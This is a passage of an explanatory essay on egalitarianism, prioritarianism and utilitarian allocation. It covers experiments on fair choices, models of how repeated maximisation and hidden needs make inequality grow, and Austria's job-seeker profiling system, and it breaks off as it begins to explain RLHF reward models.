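Parfit calls people who think inequality is bad in itself *telic egalitarians*. They face the *levelling down objection*. If a disaster blinded everyone who can see, it would remove the inequality between blind and sighted people. A telic egalitarian must say that the disaster made things better in one way, although it helped nobody. A prioritarian would say it made nothing better, because every loss of welfare lowers the weighted total she uses to judge outcomes.

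Most egalitarians care about more than equality, so they can say that the disaster made things much worse overall. The Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give this result, because taking a unit from the better-off person lowers half the total by 0.5 and reduces the penalty for the gap by only about 0.17. Parfit (2012) replies that this does not answer the objection, since a theory can be right about what is worse overall but wrong about what counts in an outcome's favour.

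The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in some respect better than one where only some people are. He argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the levelling down objection. The disagreement is about whether an outcome can be better in some respect without being better for anyone. Welfarists deny this, but someone who wants the doctor to toss a coin between Ann and Ben, even if the toss benefits neither of them, already accepts it.

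Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by holding that it is wrong to treat people unequally without good reason, but that unequal outcomes are not bad in themselves. Parfit calls them *deontic egalitarians*. They have no reason to welcome the disaster, but they also have less reason to object to inequalities that nobody caused. Parfit imagines a world in two halves, neither of which knows that the other exists. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or both are at 140. A deontic egalitarian has no complaint about the unequal world, while a prioritarian may prefer the equal one if she gives enough priority to the worse off. Nash welfare ranks the unequal world slightly higher, since the product for one person from each half is 20,000 rather than 19,600, while α = 2 ranks the equal world higher.

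### Which rule people follow

*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) tested which rule best fits people's choices on behalf of others. It asked people recruited online in the United States to imagine a hotel manager choosing one drink to serve to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example, the numbers were 3 and 4 for the most equal drink, 5 and 8 for the best by maximin, 4 and 11 for the one with the largest sum, and 12 and 2 for the one that gave a single guest the most.

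Each participant made 20 such choices. The researchers used a form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much weight each person gave to these four aims. The table shows, for each aim, the percentage of people whose choices it described best.

| Version | People | Maximin | Sum | Highest single utility | Equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human manager | 36 | 83 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
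| Robot manager | 35 | 63 | 17 | 14 | 6 |
| Robot, guests are friends | 35 | 83 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Robot, guests are strangers | 34 | 71 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Participant is one guest, but doesn't know which | 33 | 48 | 18 | 27 | 6 |

The last version imitates the veil of ignorance. Rawls expected the veil to favour maximin, but people moved towards maximising the sum and towards gambling on one very good drink. This gives Harsanyi a little support. However, the groups were small, nobody received a drink or a payment that depended on their choices, and a test across all five versions found no significant difference.

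The experiment doesn't show that people give absolute priority to the worst off. Gates and colleagues didn't test Nash welfare or any other moderate form of priority. In the example, an α-fair rule with α = 2 favours the same drink as maximin. The numbers were also small and positive, so nobody had to refuse one guest a huge gain to give the other a tiny one.

Earlier studies that Gates and colleagues review suggest that the division people choose depends heavily on context. In 1984 Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to divide fruit between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for their health, 82% chose the maximin division. When the recipients merely liked it, 28% chose maximin and 35% chose the largest sum. Some people even level down, choosing an equal division that gives everyone less. In a 2007 study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, participants tended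 to give three people 45 each when they could have given them 48, 60 and 52. Gates and colleagues suspect that participants may have missed the better division because they had to add up the values of four items.

They also asked two further groups, of 24 and 21 people, to serve the same guests two or three times. Serving the drink with 5 and 8 twice gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving the drink with 4 and 11 and then the one with 12 and 2 gives them 16 and 13, so the guest who ends up with less gets 13 instead of 10. Maximin best described the combined choices of 87% of those who served two drinks and 71% of those who served three, but it fitted their individual choices less well. People seem to have kept a running total for each guest, accepting an unequal drink in one round if they could make up for it in another.

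## How repeated maximisation can make inequality permanent

The people who served several drinks kept track of which guest had done badly and later compensated them. A planner who maximises total utility separately at each step has no reason to do this. If helping people also makes them better able to use further help, she will keep choosing the same people.

Suppose a job centre can fund one training course a month and gives it to whoever would gain most. The first trainee finds better work and makes useful contacts, so she would gain more from the next course than anyone else, and the centre picks her again. Meanwhile, everyone else's skills decline. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar pattern in scientists' reputations and called it the *Matthew effect*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

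### A model of the feedback

Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, work out what happens if this goes on indefinitely. There are N people, and at each step a planner can help M of them. If $U_i(t)$ is person i's welfare at step t, then on average

$$U_i(t+1)-U_i(t)=\begin{cases}f(U_i(t)) & \text{if } i \text{ gets help}\\ -g(U_i(t)) & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

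with random shocks on top. Both f and g are positive, so people's welfare falls when they get no help. Better-off people gain more from help, so f rises with welfare from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$. Worse-off people lose more without it, so g falls as welfare rises, from $g_{\max}$ to $g_{\min}$. Each person can have a different f and g, but the simplest results assume that these limits are the same for everyone. The planner can see everyone's welfare, so none of the inequality comes from hidden needs.

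Wu and colleagues compare six policies for choosing whom to help, where a person gains f if helped and loses g if not. The two policies they call Rawlsian help either the person with the lowest welfare or the person who would lose most without help, who is usually the same person. The three they call utilitarian help the person with the highest welfare, the largest f or the largest f + g. Choosing the largest f + g raises total welfare most at each step, because help both provides the gain and prevents the loss. The sixth policy picks people at random.

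A small example without random shocks shows how the policies diverge. One person out of four gets help at each step. Anyone with welfare below 50 gains 7 with help and loses 2 without it, while anyone at 50 or above gains 9 with help and loses 1 without it. A starts at 60, and B, C and D start at 40. Helping A raises the total by 9 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 3. Helping B raises it by 7 − 2 − 2 − 1 = 2, so a short-sighted planner helps A at this and every later step.

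| Steps | Largest immediate gain (A, B, C, D) | Total | Worst off first (A, B, C, D) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60, 40, 40, 40 | 180 | 60, 40, 40, 40 | 180 |
| 1 | 69, 38, 38, 38 | 183 | 59, 47, 38, 38 | 182 |
| 10 | 150, 20, 20, 20 | 210 | 50, 59, 50, 49 | 208 |
| 20 | 240, 0, 0, 0 | 240 | 68, 59, 67, 67 | 261 |

The short-sighted policy has the higher total for the first 12 steps. The totals are equal after 13 steps, and from then on helping the worst off first gives the higher total. By then all four people are near or above 50, so they gain more when they are helped and lose less when they are not.

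### Long-run growth

To hold steady, a person needs help in a share p of the steps, where pf = (1 − p)g, so p = g/(f + g). The *survival condition* requires that the planner has enough help for everyone even if they all gain as little and lose as much as possible:

$$N\times\frac{g_{\max}}{f_{\min}+g_{\max}}<M$$

In the example, each person needs help in at most 2/9 of the steps. Four people together need at most 8/9 of the planner's help, so the condition holds.

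Under this condition, Wu and colleagues prove that helping the worst off first eventually makes everyone's welfare grow at the same average rate:

$$\frac{M f_{\max}-(N-M)\,g_{\min}}{N}$$

In the example this is (9 − 3 × 1)/4 = 1.5 per step. Under the utilitarian policies, M people end up growing at $f_{\max}$ while everyone else declines at $g_{\max}$, so the average is

$$\frac{M f_{\max}-(N-M)\,g_{\max}}{N}$$

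which is (9 − 3 × 2)/4 = 0.75. One person gains 9 per step and three people lose 2. (For the policy that picks the largest f + g, the proof also requires f + g to rise with welfare, as it does here.)

The recipients can change early on, because shocks may push a favoured person down or a neglected one up. But the favoured person tends to rise and the others to fall, and Wu and colleagues adapt a result from insurance mathematics to show that the others may never catch up. Each new choice therefore has at least some fixed probability $q$ of being permanent, so the probability of more than $m$ changes is at most $(1-q)^m$. If $q$ were 0.1, the probability of more than 50 changes would be at most about 0.5%. People who start out equal can end up permanently unequal because of luck in the first few steps.

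The two averages differ only because $g_{\max}$ is larger than $g_{\min}$. The person who gets help eventually gains 9 under either policy, but the people a short-sighted planner neglects become poor and lose 2 per step instead of 1. If everyone always lost 2, both policies would average 0.75, and a utilitarian would be indifferent between everyone growing at 0.75 and one person growing at 9 while three decline at 2.

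Choosing at random whom to help also gives everyone a long-run growth rate of 1.5. Sharing help widely, so that nobody stays neglected for long, is therefore enough to produce this result, even without giving priority to the worst off.

### The simulation with income data

Wu and colleagues also simulated the model using starting incomes from the US Survey of Income and Program Participation. They grouped 39,720 people into 206 simulated individuals, treated income as welfare, and let the planner help one individual at each of 6,000 steps. They averaged the results over 100 draws (50 according to an appendix). The short-sighted policies led at first but fell behind after a few hundred steps. Choosing individuals at random approached the same growth rate as helping the worst off, but more slowly.

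Only the starting incomes came from the survey. The researchers chose f and g themselves, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't test whether real incomes behave this way. The survival condition is very hard to meet when help reaches few people. With one recipient out of 206, the smallest gain from help must be more than 205 times the largest loss from going without. With ten recipients per step, the ratio falls to about 20. Few social programmes help each recipient enough to meet the 205-fold requirement.

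### Would a utilitarian choose the losing policy?

The utilitarian criterion counts an act's later effects, so it doesn't recommend the losing policy in this model, which maximises the total one step at a time. At best, the person who gets help gains 9 and each of the other three loses 1, so no policy can raise the total by more than 6 per step, or the average by more than 1.5. A policy that gives priority to the worst off reaches that limit in the long run. A utilitarian who cared about the long-run total would therefore prefer that policy, or random choice, to the policies that Wu and colleagues call utilitarian.

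So the theorem is an objection to short-sighted maximisation. In reinforcement learning terms, a short-sighted planner has a discount factor γ of zero, and a larger γ can lead her to choose the fairer policy even if she doesn't care about fairness.

Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations*, find that repeated maximisation can make inequality permanent in a model of college admissions. Each year, a college admits 15% of its applicants, aiming to maximise the number who graduate. A disadvantaged group makes up 30% of applicants. Its members have the same innate ability as the other applicants, but social bias multiplies their chance of graduating by a factor s between 0.7 and 1. In one version of the model, s depends on how many members of the group the college admitted the year before, because students do better when they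 can see role models.

Suppose there are 10,000 applicants and s starts at 0.7. The strongest disadvantaged applicant then has a 70% chance of graduating, while the college can fill all 1,500 places with advantaged applicants whose chances are at least 79%. A short-sighted college therefore admits nobody from the disadvantaged group, so s stays at 0.7 and the college makes the same choice every year, producing about 1,339 graduates a year. If it instead admitted 15% of each group, it would produce about 1,263 graduates in the first year. But s would then rise to 1, and the college would produce about 1,388 graduates in every later year, so its total would be ahead by the third year. Of these two plans, a college would prefer the second if its discount factor were above about 0.61.

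Segal and colleagues computed the best policy for a range of discount factors. Policies with higher discount factors produced less bias but fewer graduates over one step, and less bias and more graduates over 150 steps. Fairness and utility agree here partly because the model gives both groups the same innate ability, so bias always wastes talent. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) reaches a similar result for a different selection process. Under its assumptions, investing in people whose scores will grow can meet a fairness target without reducing utility.

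### Estimating long-run effects

A utilitarian can look ahead only if she knows roughly what will happen. Wu and colleagues suggest that planners estimate f and g from small pilot schemes or long-running household surveys. But if a pilot ended too soon, planners who compared only the totals would choose the wrong policy. In the four-person example, the short-sighted policy would lead by 210 to 208 after a ten-step pilot.

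In practice, each step can also take years. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) note that common datasets record reoffending at two-year intervals, that students usually graduate three to six years after admission, and that loans can run for up to 30 years. A planner who revised her policy only after seeing its effects would learn very slowly. Rateike and colleagues propose learning the effects from historical data instead, which works only if people still respond to decisions as they did then. They also object to sacrificing fairness now for fairness later, because people may suffer harm in the meantime. They suggest that subsidies could sometimes achieve fairness both now and later.

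A planner who misunderstands the feedback may do the opposite of what is needed. In a second version of the admissions model, bias falls when admitted students from the disadvantaged group do well compared with the others. The far-sighted college then sets a *higher* bar for disadvantaged applicants, so that those it admits are more likely to succeed. When Segal and colleagues made the college learn which kind of feedback it faced, the methods that came closest to maximum utility weren't always the fairest.

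Simulation results about the harm also conflict. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) describes earlier work in which an agent required to give equal opportunities at each decision harmed a disadvantaged group in the long run, while an agent that simply maximised utility did not. In the paper's own simulation, both agents were equally harmful. But the utility-maximising agent in that simulation pursues its own profit, so the result is only indirect evidence about maximising everyone's total utility.

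### Job-seeker profiling in Austria

Wu and colleagues use Austria as a real example. They write that in 2020 it introduced a system that predicted job seekers' chances of finding work and offered most support to those with intermediate chances. They see this as part of a shift from a Rawlsian approach to a more utilitarian one.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed such a system. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, explain how it divided people into three groups. The top group had a predicted chance of more than 66% of getting at least three months' work in the next seven months. The bottom group had a predicted chance of less than 25% of getting at least six months' work in the next two years. Both groups would receive less support because, in the AMS's experience, expensive programmes did little to improve their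 chances. Most of the money would go to the middle group.

Advisers were never required to use the system. That requirement would have begun on 1 January 2021, according to a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, after several years of development and testing. A court annulled the ban in September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says the ruling supports the system's continued use, but AMS's *Datenschutz und Innovation vereinbar* (2025) says the service had to delete its work in 2020 and won't revive the project.

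The system could still have created the kind of feedback that Wu and colleagues describe. It used gender, age, citizenship and health, and one published version of the model lowered a person's score for being a woman. Allhutter and colleagues warn that people from groups that already face discrimination were more likely to be placed in the bottom group and get less help. If they then did worse, the new data would lower the next predictions for people like them. This is plausible, but the system was banned before anyone could observe it over the long run. Advisers could also have overruled the system, and people under 25 would have kept full support whatever their group.

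Directing help to the middle group also differs from the policies in the main theorem, which keep choosing people at the top. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues cover a case closer to the Austrian one, in which the effect of help rises with welfare up to a point and then falls. For this case they prove only that helping the worst off first does at least as well with some positive probability, which is much weaker than their main result.

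### When income stands in for welfare

The feedback starts only if help adds more utility for people who are already better off, which may not be the case even if it adds more to their income. Suppose the numbers in the four-person example are incomes and each person's utility is the logarithm of income. At the first step, help would leave A with 69 instead of 59, or B with 47 instead of 38. The gain in utility would be ln(69/59) ≈ 0.16 for A and ln(47/38) ≈ 0.21 for B. Even a short-sighted utilitarian would therefore help B, although A would gain more income.

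*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes falling marginal utility of this kind as a standard assumption in development economics. Under this assumption, the difference between maximising utility and helping the poorest can be small. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) compares policies that minimise the poverty gap, meaning how far people fall below the poverty line, with policies that maximise average log consumption on the same budgets. When the poverty-gap policies reduced poverty to 1% in every country studied, welfare was only 1% lower than under the log-consumption policies.

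But the people who gain most aren't always the poorest. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya, using machine learning to predict who was most deprived and who would benefit most. They found that choosing recipients only by deprivation was unattractive under standard measures of social welfare, unless the planner had an extreme preference for redistribution. This shows that a planner who maximises gains may have to pass over some of the people in greatest need, though it doesn't confirm the runaway feedback in the model.

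### When the largest total leaves people behind

Looking further ahead doesn't always reconcile maximising the sum with concern for the worst off. Wu and colleagues also consider a *ruin condition*, under which the planner has too little help to keep everyone from declining, even if they all gain as much and lose as little as possible. Suppose the gain from help still runs from 7 to 9, but the loss without it runs from 5 for the worst off to 4 for the best off. Helping one person then adds at most 9 per step, while the other three lose at least 12 in total.

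The theorem's conclusion reverses under this condition. If the planner always helps the worst off, all four people become poor and decline together. If she keeps helping one person, that person prospers and the other three decline faster, but the average across all four is higher than under the first plan. Wu and colleagues don't consider a third plan, in which the planner shares her help among three people who start out well off and gives none to the fourth.

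| Plan | Long-run change per step | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst off first | −2 for everyone | −2 |
| Always the same person | +9 for one, −5 for three | −1.5 |
| Share among three | +⅓ for three, −5 for one | −1 |

The third plan has the highest average, so a far-sighted utilitarian would choose it, abandoning fewer people than a short-sighted one would but still abandoning somebody. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off would let everyone decline by 2 per step rather than let the fourth person decline by 5. Both answers are uncomfortable, but I find it hard to accept that three people should be ruined only to slow the ruin of a fourth.

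Sometimes neither the survival condition nor the ruin condition holds, for example if losses run from 3 to 2. Wu and colleagues leave open which policy does better in such cases. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) points out that the choice of rule can itself decide whether there is a crisis, which is a problem for a planner who wants to use a utilitarian rule in a crisis and a Rawlsian rule in normal times. Suppose two patients need one ventilator, and total welfare will be 12 if the healthier patient gets it and 9 if the sicker one does. If anything below 10 counts as a crisis, following the Rawlsian rule and treating the sicker patient creates a crisis, in which that rule no longer applies. Following the utilitarian rule and treating the healthier patient prevents the crisis, so the planner's reason for using that rule is gone.

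Maximising the sum can also mean leaving people behind even when the planner could keep everyone's welfare growing, if some people gain more from help than others, as in the disability example. Wu and colleagues simulated populations with different limits on f and g. In the long run, helping the person with the lowest welfare still tended to work better than helping the person with the highest, but only when the differences between people were limited.

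Suppose a planner can help either Ann or Ben at each step. Ann gains 20 from help, Ben gains 2, and each loses 1 without it, however well off they are. If the planner always helps whoever is worse off, Ann gets help in about an eighth of the steps, and both gain about 1.6 per step on average. If the planner always helps Ann, Ann gains 20 per step and Ben loses 1, an average gain of 9.5 per person. A utilitarian planner would therefore never switch to helping Ben, however far ahead she looked.

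## How hidden needs can make inequality grow

A planner who always helps whoever gains most can make inequality permanent even when she sees exactly how well off everyone is. If she can't see what people need, inequality can grow for a different reason. She has to give people an incentive to report their needs honestly, and the effects of these incentives build up over time.

Suppose Ann and Ben share 2 units of food. Ann is ill this month and gets a utility of 1.5 ln c from c units, while Ben is well and gets 0.5 ln c. Utility here means satisfied preference on a common scale, which the planner treats as a measure of welfare. Total utility is largest when their marginal utilities, 1.5/c and 0.5/c, are equal, so Ann should get 1.5 units and Ben 0.5. The total is then about 0.26, compared with 0 for an equal split.

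If the planner gives the larger share to whoever says they are ill, Ben will also claim to be ill. He knows his need and gains by misstating it, so this problem differs from that of honest but unreliable answers. The planner then has two identical claims and can only split the food equally, so Ann gets nothing extra for being ill.

To learn anything, the planner has to attach a cost to the claim, one that people in real need will accept and others won't. A smaller share later can do this. Suppose there are many people and 1 unit of food per person each day. Today half of them have a need of 1.5 and half have a need of 0.5, but tomorrow everyone will have a need of 1. The planner offers these shares:

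| Claim | Food today | Food tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High need | 1.40 | 0.79 |
| Low need | 0.60 | 1.21 |

Someone with a low need who claims a high one gets extra food today, which adds about 0.42 to his utility, but he loses the same amount of utility tomorrow, so he has no reason to lie. Someone with a high need gets three times as much utility from the extra food and will gladly accept less tomorrow. If the two days count equally, no other scheme that keeps people honest produces more total utility. This scheme achieves about 78% of the gain that a planner could achieve if she could see everyone's needs. But because of what people claim today, some will have 50% more food than others tomorrow, when everyone's need is the same.

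### The model of Atkeson and Lucas

Atkeson and Lucas (1992), in *On Efficient Distribution With Private Information*, worked out what happens when people make such claims in every period, forever. A large population shares a fixed amount of a good that nobody can store. Each person's need, θ, varies randomly from one period to the next, averages 1, and doesn't depend on anyone else's need or on the person's own past. Consuming c gives a utility of θu(c), and marginal utility falls as c rises.

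Each of these people lives for ever, but we can also think of them as families. Each generation then lives for one period and gives its child's utility a weight of β, which is below 1:

$$v_t=\mathbb{E}[\theta_t u(c_t)+\beta v_{t+1}]$$

If the planner could see θ, she would give people more whenever their need was high and ignore their past. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note on Dynamic Insurance* (2012) explains that this fails when she can't see θ, because everyone would report the highest possible need. She therefore has to make later consumption depend on earlier claims.

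She doesn't have to remember every claim, though. Past needs reveal nothing about future ones, so all she needs to know about a family is its *promised utility*, v, the total she has committed herself to giving it from now on. For each possible claim θ, she chooses a utility from consumption now, $u_\theta$, and a new promise for the next period, $w_\theta$. If $p_\theta$ is the probability of need θ, her choices must satisfy the *promise-keeping constraint*,

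$$v=\sum_\theta p_\theta(\theta u_\theta+\beta w_\theta)$$

which means that the family gets on average what she promised. They must also satisfy a *truth-telling constraint* for every true need θ and every false claim θ′:

$$\theta u_\theta+\beta w_\theta\ \ge\ \theta u_{\theta'}+\beta w_{\theta'}$$

With only a high need H and a low need L, adding the two truth-telling constraints gives

$$(\theta_H-\theta_L)(u_H-u_L)\ge0$$

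so a claim of high need can't bring less consumption now. If it brings more, it must also bring a smaller promise, or everyone would make it. The planner wants to help people in need as much as she can without encouraging lies, so she makes people with a low need exactly indifferent:

$$\beta(w_L-w_H)=\theta_L(u_H-u_L)$$

The right side is what such a person would gain now by lying, and the left side is what the family would lose later as a result.

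### Why promises drift downwards

Because marginal utility falls, spreading a reward or penalty over all later periods takes fewer resources than concentrating it in one. A single claim about its needs therefore permanently changes what a family can expect. New claims add further changes, and the family has no tendency to return to where it started.

Farhi and Werning (2005), in *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation*, present this as an argument about costs. Let K(v) be the lowest cost of keeping a promise of v, C(u) the consumption needed to produce utility u, and q the value now of a unit of consumption in the next period. The planner solves

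$$K(v)=\min\sum_\theta p_\theta\,[C(u_\theta)+qK(w_\theta)]$$

subject to the two constraints. Suppose she has to raise v by a small amount Δ. She can do this by raising every $w_\theta$ by Δ/β, which adds Δ to both sides of every truth-telling constraint and so gives nobody a new reason to lie. If her plan was already the cheapest, the cost of this change must equal K′(v)Δ. It follows that

$$\sum_\theta p_\theta K'(w_\theta)=\frac{\beta}{q}K'(v)$$

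If u is the logarithm of consumption, q equals β. The marginal cost of a family's promise is then a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. It can't be negative, because giving people more utility always takes resources. According to the martingale convergence theorem, a non-negative martingale settles at a finite value with probability 1. This value can't be positive, because the planner has to keep offering different promises for different claims. The marginal cost must therefore settle at zero, which means that the family's promise falls towards the worst possible level and its consumption tends to zero.

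This is true of almost every family, although total consumption never falls. To see how, suppose u is logarithmic, needs are again 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, and β is ½. All later generations together then have a weight of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, the same as tomorrow had in the two-day example, so the same numbers apply. A family's *entitlement* is the amount it can expect to consume on average. A generation that claims a high need consumes 1.40 times its entitlement and leaves its child an entitlement 0.79 times its own. For a generation that claims a low need, the figures are 0.60 and 1.21.

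The average of 1.21 and 0.79 is 1, so the total stays the same. But a family that makes one claim of each kind ends up with 1.21 × 0.79 ≈ 0.96 of what it had. If everyone starts with an entitlement of 1, this is what happens:

| Generations | Entitlement of the middle family | Families above the average | Their share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.80 | 38% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 14% | 84% |
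| 1,000 | Less than a billionth | 0.05% | Over 99.9% |

Over time, inequality grows without bound, almost every family's consumption tends to zero, and an ever-smaller fraction of families has nearly everything. Economists call this *immiseration*. A derivation on MIT OpenCourseWare covers every utility function of the form $c^{1-\sigma}/(1-\sigma)$. In each case, a family's entitlement is repeatedly multiplied by random factors that average 1.

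Reaching the limit can take a very long time. If a generation lasts 30 years, the second row of the table describes a society after 3,000 years. If β were 0.9, people would care so much about the future that changing their entitlement by about 3% would be enough to keep them honest. The middle family would then take about 1,600 periods to lose half of what it started with. The result is therefore more useful for showing the direction of the best policy's effect than for forecasting.

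Real needs also last longer than the model allows, since someone ill this year is more likely to be ill next year. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025), in *Insurance and Inequality with Persistent Private Information*, studied a related problem in which people hide their incomes, which can persist but tend to return towards an average. Immiseration still follows, and greater persistence made it faster in their simulations. Permanent shocks seem to be the exception, as Noah Williams found in 2011 that consumption then rises towards its upper limit.

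### Where the inequality comes from

The families that end up rich in the model are those whose ancestors happened to need little. Nobody is more deserving or better at turning consumption into utility in the long run. Everyone can start with the same promise, and the planner can give every family equal weight. There is also no rich-get-richer feedback, and every new generation has the same chance of each need as any other.

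The inequality comes from the incentives that keep people honest, and Bloedel and colleagues explain why these incentives push people down rather than up. A poor person cares more about a small change in consumption than a rich one does, so the planner can reward and punish poor people with smaller changes. In the example, a gap of 0.42 units between the two promises deters lying by a family with an entitlement of 1, and a gap of 0.042 units works equally well for a family with an entitlement of 0.1.

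This appeals to the planner only because of whose welfare she maximises. She counts the first generation's welfare directly, and that of later generations only as far as their ancestors care about them. With β = ½, the tenth generation after the first has a weight of 1/1,024, so making it poor barely lowers her total while giving the first generation a reason to be honest about its needs. Farhi and Werning point out that people would value insurance against the luck of the family they are born into. The first generation has already been born, so it does not need this insurance.

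### Counting later generations directly

Farhi and Werning change only the planner's discount factor in the model, setting it to $\hat\beta$, which is higher than β. They show that this higher factor can come from valuing later generations for their own sake. Suppose the planner adds up every generation's utility $v_t$, weighting generation t by $\alpha^t$. A child then counts both through its parent's concern and in its own right. If α is greater than β, the planner's long-run discount factor is α.

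This criterion counts the child's welfare more than once, much as the village's total counted Ana's gain twice when Ben supported the clinic for her sake. A planner can avoid this by adding up only the utility each generation gets from its own consumption, $\theta_t u(c_t)$, weighted by $\hat\beta^t$. Farhi and Werning use this simpler criterion for most of their analysis.

Let k(v) be the value to the planner of a family with promise v, after subtracting the cost of the resources it uses. She now cares more about distant descendants than their ancestors do, so leaving a family in misery is bad by her own standard as well as theirs. The value k(v) therefore rises to a peak at some moderate promise v\* and falls beyond it. The earlier argument now gives

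$$\sum_\theta p_\theta k'(w_\theta)=\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}k'(v)$$

The slope k′ is positive below v\*, zero at v\* and negative above it. Because β/$\hat\beta$ is less than 1, the slope moves towards zero on average, so families tend to return towards v\*. In the original model, the slope could reach zero only at the worst possible promise.

In one of Farhi and Werning's examples, β is 0.9, $\hat\beta$ is 0.975, utility is logarithmic, needs are 1.2 or 0.75 with equal probability, and average consumption is 0.6. The expected slope shrinks by about 8% per generation, halving in about nine generations, and inequality no longer grows for ever. The long-run distribution of family welfare, measured as the constant consumption that would be equally good, is bell-shaped, and they plot it on a scale that runs only from 0.57 to 0.66. Under their conditions, any gap between the two discount factors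 prevents immiseration, but the distribution spreads out as the gap narrows.

Parents' claims still affect their children under this policy, but the effect fades in later generations. In a second version of the model, people hide how productive they are instead of how much they need. A government could then achieve the best outcome with an income tax and an estate tax. With the interest rate that Farhi and Werning choose, the estate tax is on average a subsidy, because parents leave less to their children than the planner would like. Richer parents get a smaller subsidy, which makes the tax progressive.

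In *Opportunity and Social Mobility* (2005), the economist Christopher Phelan goes further and gives all generations equal weight. He argues that when people need incentives, an efficient society must have both unequal opportunity and social mobility. Children start life with different prospects because of what their parents did, but no family stays at the bottom for ever.

These results greatly weaken immiseration as an objection to utilitarianism. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally has no obvious reason to count people born later only through their ancestors' feelings. But some inequality remains, because even Phelan's planner has to treat some children worse than others to keep their parents honest.

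### A floor under promised utility

The planner could also refuse to let anyone's promised utility fall below a fixed level. *Efficiency and Equality in a Simple Model of Efficient Unemployment Insurance* (Atkeson and Lucas, 1993) adds this rule to a model in which each worker either finds a job opportunity or doesn't, and nobody else can tell whether someone without work is unlucky or has turned a job down.

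The need to reward work still pushes promises down, so some workers reach the floor. If the interest rate is very low, everyone eventually gets stuck there. At a higher rate, a worker at the floor who reports a job in effect saves some of the earnings and so gets a higher promise for the next period. The distribution then becomes stable. Families rise and fall with their luck, and only some people are at the floor at any time.

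Atkeson and Lucas say that the floor is an extra constraint that doesn't follow from efficiency. They interpret it as a limit on how much of their heirs' consumption living family members can sell. By the first generation's standard, a floor cannot raise the total, because the planner could already have chosen any policy that satisfies it. The case for a floor therefore has to rest on concern for the people who would otherwise fall below it.

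### When utility is linear

Immiseration also depends on how quickly marginal utility falls. Olszewski and Safronov assume in *Efficient dynamic allocations in endowment economies with linear utilities and private information* that it doesn't fall at all, so c units give a person with need θ a utility of θc. The planner would then like to give everything to people with a high need.

The planner can sometimes avoid immiseration without lowering total utility. If many people have a high need, each gets only a little, and people with a low need may prefer to wait for more later. When they strictly prefer to wait, the planner has some room to choose between equally efficient policies. If a family's promise falls below a certain level, she can pause its consumption and give its share to other people with a high need. The family's promise then recovers, and it starts consuming again. Every family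 therefore has a guaranteed minimum.

For other parameter values, immiseration is the only efficient outcome even with linear utility. Olszewski and Safronov believe that the conflict between efficiency and fairness should be modest when marginal utility falls only slightly. This is only partly reassuring, because the condition holds only if an extra unit of food helps a rich person almost as much as a poor one with the same need.

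### How far the model applies

Atkeson and Lucas assume that everyone stays in the plan forever. In practice, a family whose prospects had become bad enough would leave if it could. Zilberman, Carrasco and Hemsley (2018), in *Risk Sharing Contracts with Private Information and One-Sided Commitment*, study people who hide their incomes from a lender and can leave at any time to live on those incomes alone. Once people are as badly off as they would be on their own, the lender can no longer use promises about the future to keep most of them honest. If very high incomes are rare enough, the lender does better by never making anyone that badly off, and a stable distribution exists.

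Governments can't bind their successors permanently either. Farhi and Werning describe work by Christopher Sleet and Sevin Yeltekin on a planner who cares only about the current generation and can abandon old promises. In the long run, the best policy she can sustain is the same as that of a more patient planner who keeps her promises. A government that can't credibly threaten people's distant descendants may therefore treat those descendants better.

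The model also has a fixed amount to share. In *Enduring Relationships in an Economy with Capital and Private Information*, Khan, Popov and Ravikumar (2020) instead let people invest and hide how productive their capital is. Inequality still grows without limit, but if production is efficient enough, everyone's consumption grows too, so people become poor only relative to others. Inequality would also grow without limit if these people had no insurance, and when they are patient enough, the best insurance slows that growth.

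The most important assumption for actual welfare policy may be that nobody can check a claim. Doctors examine people who claim disability benefits, and even an imperfect check can replace much of the penalty on honest claimants. In the two-day example, suppose a test detects half of all false claims and never flags an honest one. Someone with a low need who lies to get 1.5 units instead of 0.5 gains 0.5 ln 3 ≈ 0.55 today. If being caught means losing two-thirds of tomorrow's unit, his expected loss is also 0.5 ln 3. The planner can therefore divide today's food exactly as she would if she could see everyone's needs, and give everyone an equal share tomorrow. But if the test sometimes flags honest claims, some people who were ill today will go hungry tomorrow.

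## Estimating total utility from many people's judgments

Utility here means satisfied preference. Developers who train a language model for millions of users can't see anyone's utility either. They usually ask each person very little, often just which of two answers is better. People then have little room to exaggerate, but developers also learn little about how much the choice matters to each person.

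### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer y a score r(y), so that the scores predict the raters' choices. They usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

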